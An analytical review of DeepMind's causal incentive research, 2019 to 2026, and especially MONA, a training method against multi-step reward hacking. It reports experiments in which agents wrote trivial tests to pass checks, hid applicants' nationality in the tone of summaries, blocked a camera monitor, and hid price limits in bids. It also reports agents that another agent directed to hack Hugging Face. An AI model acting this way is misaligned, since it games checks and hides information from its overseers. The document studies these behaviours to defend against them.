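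Language-model agents have at least the kind of ability that the 2025 theorem is about. METR (November 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeed about half the time on some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. They probably could not do this without having learned a good deal about how software behaves.

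But that inference rests on common sense, and the theorems do not yet make it rigorous. A language-model agent working on a computer sees only part of the computer's state, which may change while it works, and the agent's choices are usually partly random. Nayebi's results allow for the randomness and the limited view, but still require a family of test tasks with known odds. METR's success rate cannot stand in for 1 − δ, because δ is measured relative to the best possible policy, whose performance is unknown.

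Extracting a model would be harder still. Even the environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 50 goals for each, a complete extraction by the lever method could take up to 100,000 queries. The number of combinations grows with the square of the number of states, and a computer has too many states to list. The method for robust agents assumes unlimited exact answers about the agent's policy. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments this method would need if each returned only one sampled action, as is typical with a language model.

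The other obstacle is identifying the agent's goal, which the theorems treat as known. A language-model agent's prompt may not be a reliable guide to its goal, since the 2025 evaluation suggests that models pursue goals given in prompts only in part, and the prompt may not come from a person. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and according to Levine another AI agent had given them this goal. An observer could not have inferred what they were trying to do from their training objective or their operators' instructions.

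## How far the work shaped safety practice, 2019 to 2026

The best evidence that a theory has shaped safety practice would be an AI model that a company trained or released differently because of it. A place in the company's official safety plan is weaker evidence, since plans include ideas that nobody uses. A training method that grew out of the theory shows that the theory can be useful, but not that anyone relies on it. Citations and shared vocabulary are the weakest evidence, because researchers often cite work they don't use, and people discussed the incentives of AI systems long before 2019.

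### Models in use

DeepMind's reviews of its safety research from 2024 and 2026 contain no example of a model that the company trained or released differently because of an incentive diagram. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a team that now focuses more on "landing things in production" and gives several examples. The defences against misuse of Gemini, Google's main AI model, include probes of the model's internal activity. Monitoring systems watch AI agents that the company uses internally. Another group works with the Gemini developers on how training after the initial phase affects the model's safety.

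Shah and Farquhar don't connect any of this to the causal work. Their paragraph on that work ends with the hope of developing "practical tools that can be applied to agentic systems". The lack of a stated connection isn't conclusive, because they also write that the team has not published most of its work on mitigations.

### DeepMind's plans and summaries

In early 2023, Everitt led the causal alignment project, one of five in Rohin Shah's alignment team at DeepMind. The company put more effort into human oversight of AI systems, interpretability, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Its strategy also included detecting whether a model is goal-directed, and the group's method for discovering agents would have fitted there.

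The order of priorities was much the same in August 2024. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) named three "big bets": amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI; frontier safety, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities; and interpretability. They described the causal work separately, as a "long-running stream of research" that continued to inform ways of managing an agent's incentives, such as process supervision, which rewards a system for good steps instead of good results. They also thought it could help in designing checks on whether an agent behaves consistently over long periods.

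The stream survived when the team cut back another, the "science of deep learning". According to the same summary, the team had decided not to invest further in that work because the hope that a better understanding of training would improve safety had mostly not worked out.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's overall technical plan. Its 23 core contributors include Everitt, Kenton, Krakovna and Farquhar. None of the main headings in the part on misalignment is about causal incentives, but the plan does include MONA, a training method that its designers analysed using causal influence diagrams. MONA comes under "safer design patterns", which are design choices meant to support the main defences but not enough on their own.

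Incentive analysis could have had a larger role in the plan's safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. In one kind of safety case, developers argue from the training process that the system must be pursuing the intended goal. Shah and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation a serious problem for such arguments, because it is hard to show that training covered the situations the system will face later. They work out concrete safety cases only for systems that are unable to cause severe harm and for systems that safeguards would stop from causing it.

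In the 2026 summary, causal alignment has a single paragraph and is not among the highlights. The paragraph covers the theorem that general agents contain world models and the evaluations of goal-directedness in language models, but it doesn't mention incentives. Shah and Farquhar discuss MONA under amplified oversight, and they don't repeat the 2024 statement that the causal work informs mitigations. The causal research therefore remained part of the team's work, but without its most direct stated link to mitigations.

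### How MONA works

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is the most likely practical descendant of the incentive theory. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent reward hacking that takes at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the lack of monitoring. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designer would reject if they understood it.

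An ordinary reinforcement learning agent in state s chooses the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

It will therefore accept a worse result now if that sets up a better one later. An agent trained with MONA instead maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer.

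Suppose an AI first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 0.1 for writing correct tests and up to 1 for the share of those tests that its program passes. Typical scores might be:

| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Trivial tests | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Ordinary training credits the first step with the total, so the AI learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits the first step with only 0.09, so the AI gains nothing by making its later work easier. It also gains nothing by writing thorough tests, because the overseer in this example checks only whether the tests are correct. Any thoroughness has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's earlier training.

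### What the diagrams added

Farquhar and colleagues drew the two kinds of agent as causal influence diagrams and applied the test for instrumental control incentives from *Agent Incentives*. With ordinary training, the action aᵢ has a path to every later reward:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

All later states and rewards are on such paths, so the diagram admits an incentive to control each of them. With MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count as utilities for aᵢ. Later states have no path to either, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them when it chooses aᵢ.

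The diagram also shows that the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer, because a path leads from the action through the current state to the approval. The agent could, for example, make a bad action look promising. MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program in the programming task that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer.

Farquhar and colleagues use the theory a little loosely. They state in a theorem that the agents have certain incentives, but the graphical test shows only that the agents have them in some model with that graph. They also informally describe the incentive in terms of what the agent would gain by controlling a variable directly, which is closer to value of control. Neither slip affects the result that matters for safety, because the test is sound, meaning that there is no incentive if the graph has no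 path.

MONA resembles a path-specific objective that treats everything after the current step as delicate. The designer needs an overseer who can recognize a useful step, but doesn't have to choose a variable to protect or estimate what its value would have been under a safe default. For a language model, finding such an overseer seems much easier than building a causal model of its users.

### The experiments

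Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on the programming task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well for training to show much improvement. They trained it ten times with each method, using 649 problems.

After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent asked to write a sorting function wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its function returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent wrote a function that sorted the list. Overall, the MONA agents earned less training reward but wrote better programs, as judged by thorough tests that the agents had not written.

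In the second experiment, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. The researchers set up the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Comparing income with expenses gave the correct decision only 70% of the time. The model wrote a summary, with a penalty for referring to nationality, then made its decision from the summary alone. It earned 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

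Ordinary agents earned a reward above 0.4 and almost never incurred the penalty. They summarized similar finances more negatively when the applicant was English, then based the decision on the summary's tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, their reward fell sharply. The MONA agents averaged about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect them.

Because of a programming mistake, one experiment rewarded references to nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty caused them.

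The third experiment used a small grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so they could push in both. MONA agents pushed in one box, as intended. MONA was also used to retrain an agent that had blocked the camera every time before retraining, and the result showed that it can remove a hack an agent has already learned.

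However, the approval in this experiment came from a policy that already did the task correctly. The researchers added random errors to imitate a less reliable overseer, but few real overseers already know the right answer. With very noisy approval, MONA was worse at preventing the hack than with no approval.

A fourth experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training produced no stable collusion for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected them to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, including hiding their price limits in the decimals of their bids, but never settled on one.

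### When approval depends on results

One variation on the loan experiment shows how an incentive diagram can help before training. A separate, fixed copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the agent's approval depended on how that decision turned out. The agent soon began using tone to signal nationality again. A diagram of this setup would have shown the risk, because a path runs from the summary through the fixed model's decision to the approval.

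A diagram would be less help with another case that Farquhar and colleagues consider. Suppose the overseer bases approval on a prediction market. Traders who notice the hidden signal will expect the agent to earn a high reward, and the overseer may then approve the summary without knowing why the traders favour it. If the diagram shows only that the summary affects the approval, it looks the same as it would if a careful person read the summary and made the forecast. The two cases differ in how the forecasters reach their judgement, which the diagram doesn't show because it happens inside a node.

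### Did the method come from the theory?

Sebastian Farquhar led both the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives and the research on MONA, and developed MONA's initial goals and plan with Shah. At least one of the people who started the project therefore already knew the theory. This makes an influence plausible, but it doesn't show that the method came from the theory.

Some evidence suggests that MONA did not originate in the work on causal influence diagrams. In 2014, five years before DeepMind's first paper on the diagrams, Paul Christiano had proposed agents that act on an overseer's approval. Everitt is not an author of the MONA paper. Its acknowledgements thank Everitt for conversations about "applying the causal incentive diagram framework to our work", which suggests that the work came before the analysis.

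Farquhar and colleagues point out that the recommender Everitt and colleagues redesigned in 2021 is a special case of MONA, with approval in the form of predicted clicks but no immediate reward. They also describe MONA as similar to "decoupled approval", which Everitt helped develop in 2020 to prevent reward tampering. The causal theory is probably one of several sources for MONA. The theory's clearest contribution was a short proof of which incentives MONA removes.

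### Use by other groups

Farquhar and colleagues released the code for the grid experiment. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) builds on that code to reproduce the experiment and examine approval that a system has to learn instead of being given. It suggests trying the method in medicine and in safety tests for self-driving cars, where a vehicle might learn to do well in the tested scenarios and drive less cautiously elsewhere. It notes that the approval signal would be hard to construct in medicine because a patient's condition involves so many variables. The project shows independent interest in MONA, but only indirect interest in the theory of incentives.

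*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), by researchers with funding for KAIST, a South Korean university, is closer to the original programme. It puts causal influence diagrams in the prompts of language-model agents, and it cites the group's 2019 and 2021 papers on incentives, its software library PyCID, and the theorem on robust agents. DeepMind's researchers had used the diagrams to analyse a system from outside, usually before training. In a prompt, the diagrams are meant to help the agent itself make safer decisions.

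Another recent paper, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), cites the theory mainly to explain how its own approach differs. It proposes software for personal AI agents that work for someone over a long period. The paper calls the incentive analysis of Everitt and colleagues "descriptive" because it starts from a given causal graph and works out what the agent has an incentive to do. Its own method is to add an incentive to a running agent and measure whether the agent's behaviour changes. If the incentive never enters the agent's decision problem, the measured response is zero, even if the designers call it an incentive. The paper does take some of its safety constraints from research on corrigibility and reward tampering.

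The label "descriptive" fits the graphical tests but fits the programme as a whole less well, because Everitt and colleagues also proposed changes to objectives, including the recommender's. But the tests alone cannot show that a real agent responds to the incentives in its diagram, and developers of agents already in use will usually want to measure that.

Benthall and Lujan used the group's models as a foundation for their economic framework. They observe that economists have been slower than computer scientists to adopt Pearl's causal graphs. Their paper is evidence that the ideas can be used in another field, but weaker evidence that outsiders have adopted them, because Benthall belonged to the working group.

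Shared vocabulary is harder to interpret as evidence of influence. DeepMind's 2025 plan describes misalignment partly as a result of rewards that "incentivize bad behavior", but someone who had never seen an influence diagram could have written that. Even people who use the theory can be casual about its terms, and Farquhar and colleagues sometimes call the diagrams "causal incentive diagrams". More specific ideas, such as the difference between affecting something as a means to an end and affecting it by accident, would be better evidence than the word "incentive".

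### Why little of it reached practice

One explanation is that language models are hard to represent in these graphs. The experiments with MONA partly support this. Farquhar and colleagues' diagram was easy to draw and fits almost any task because it contains only states, actions, rewards and approvals, but it is too general to show how an agent might cheat in a particular task. A diagram would have needed a node for the summary's tone to expose the hack in the loan experiment. The researchers could easily add one after seeing the agent's behaviour, but might not have thought of it beforehand.

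Another difficulty is that developers usually need to know how much of something is safe. One version of MONA lets the agent plan a fixed number of steps ahead. In the grid, planning further ahead made agents better at the task but more likely to block the camera. A causal influence diagram shows which later states the agent would gain a reason to control, but not how many steps to allow. Planning further ahead does not always increase an agent's total reward, either. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that considers only the next step earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

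In their 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues call for researchers to measure how much each safer design reduces performance, under conditions as close as possible to real use. They think that very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they mainly want safety measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. They write of approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees that "it is unclear that they will be ready in time". They also doubt whether a mathematical theory could ever cover everything an AI system might encounter in open-ended use. They prefer research areas that already have empirical support.

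Developers may also not need the theory's remedies yet. Farquhar and colleagues write that "for current systems, MONA is probably unnecessary" and recommend better monitoring first. Developers can still notice most reward hacking and change the reward to stop it. MONA would also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. The researchers give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA probably would not have learned it, because the overseer would not have approved.

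Even a perfect incentive analysis doesn't establish what the trained system will do. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that training a system to be short-sighted may not be very useful, because the system could still learn to plan on its own. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might pursue a hack that its reinforcement learning didn't encourage, for example because of a "character" it acquired in other training. This uncertainty is probably a deeper obstacle than the difficulty of drawing graphs, because better software could help with the graphs but wouldn't show whether a system has adopted the goal its training rewards.

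Staffing may also have mattered, since the working group was small and consisted largely of students. But a small team can produce a usable method, as the seven people who wrote the MONA paper did. Staffing is also partly a result of the other problems, because a company assigns people to the research it expects to be useful. DeepMind's main safety team grew by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in the first part of 2024, but its leaders gave priority to other research.

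### The case for patience

The programme's defence is that theory can take years to become useful and may do so in unexpected ways. The test for instrumental control incentives appeared in 2021, with examples about grade prediction and recommended posts. Four years later it was the basis of a proof about training language models to write code. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar case for MONA, arguing that researchers should study methods for much more capable systems now, because it may be too late to begin once overseers can no longer detect reward hacking.

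The team's leaders also gave a more general reason in 2024. Shah and colleagues wrote that the theorem on robust agents suggests that "some causal tools are likely to apply to any sufficiently powerful agent". If so, research on causal models is less likely to become obsolete when developers change how they build AI. The 2025 plan also acknowledges that some research with slow returns is worth funding, such as the study of agents' foundations and formal methods.

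That argument justifies some investment, but one could make it for almost any theory that has not yet been useful. DeepMind's interpretability team put its own work to a harder test. In 2024 it was concentrating on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's activity into parts that people can understand. Shah and Farquhar report that the team then tried them on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of its effort to other methods. Its researchers later helped put probes into production.

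Researchers could test incentive diagrams in a similar way. Before a set of agents is trained, one group would use diagrams to predict which hacks each agent will learn, and an equally experienced group would predict without them. Comparing both sets of predictions with what the agents learn would show whether the diagrams helped. The loan experiment with the fixed decision-maker would be a good case to include, because the hack returned there even though the agent was still optimizing only one step at a time.
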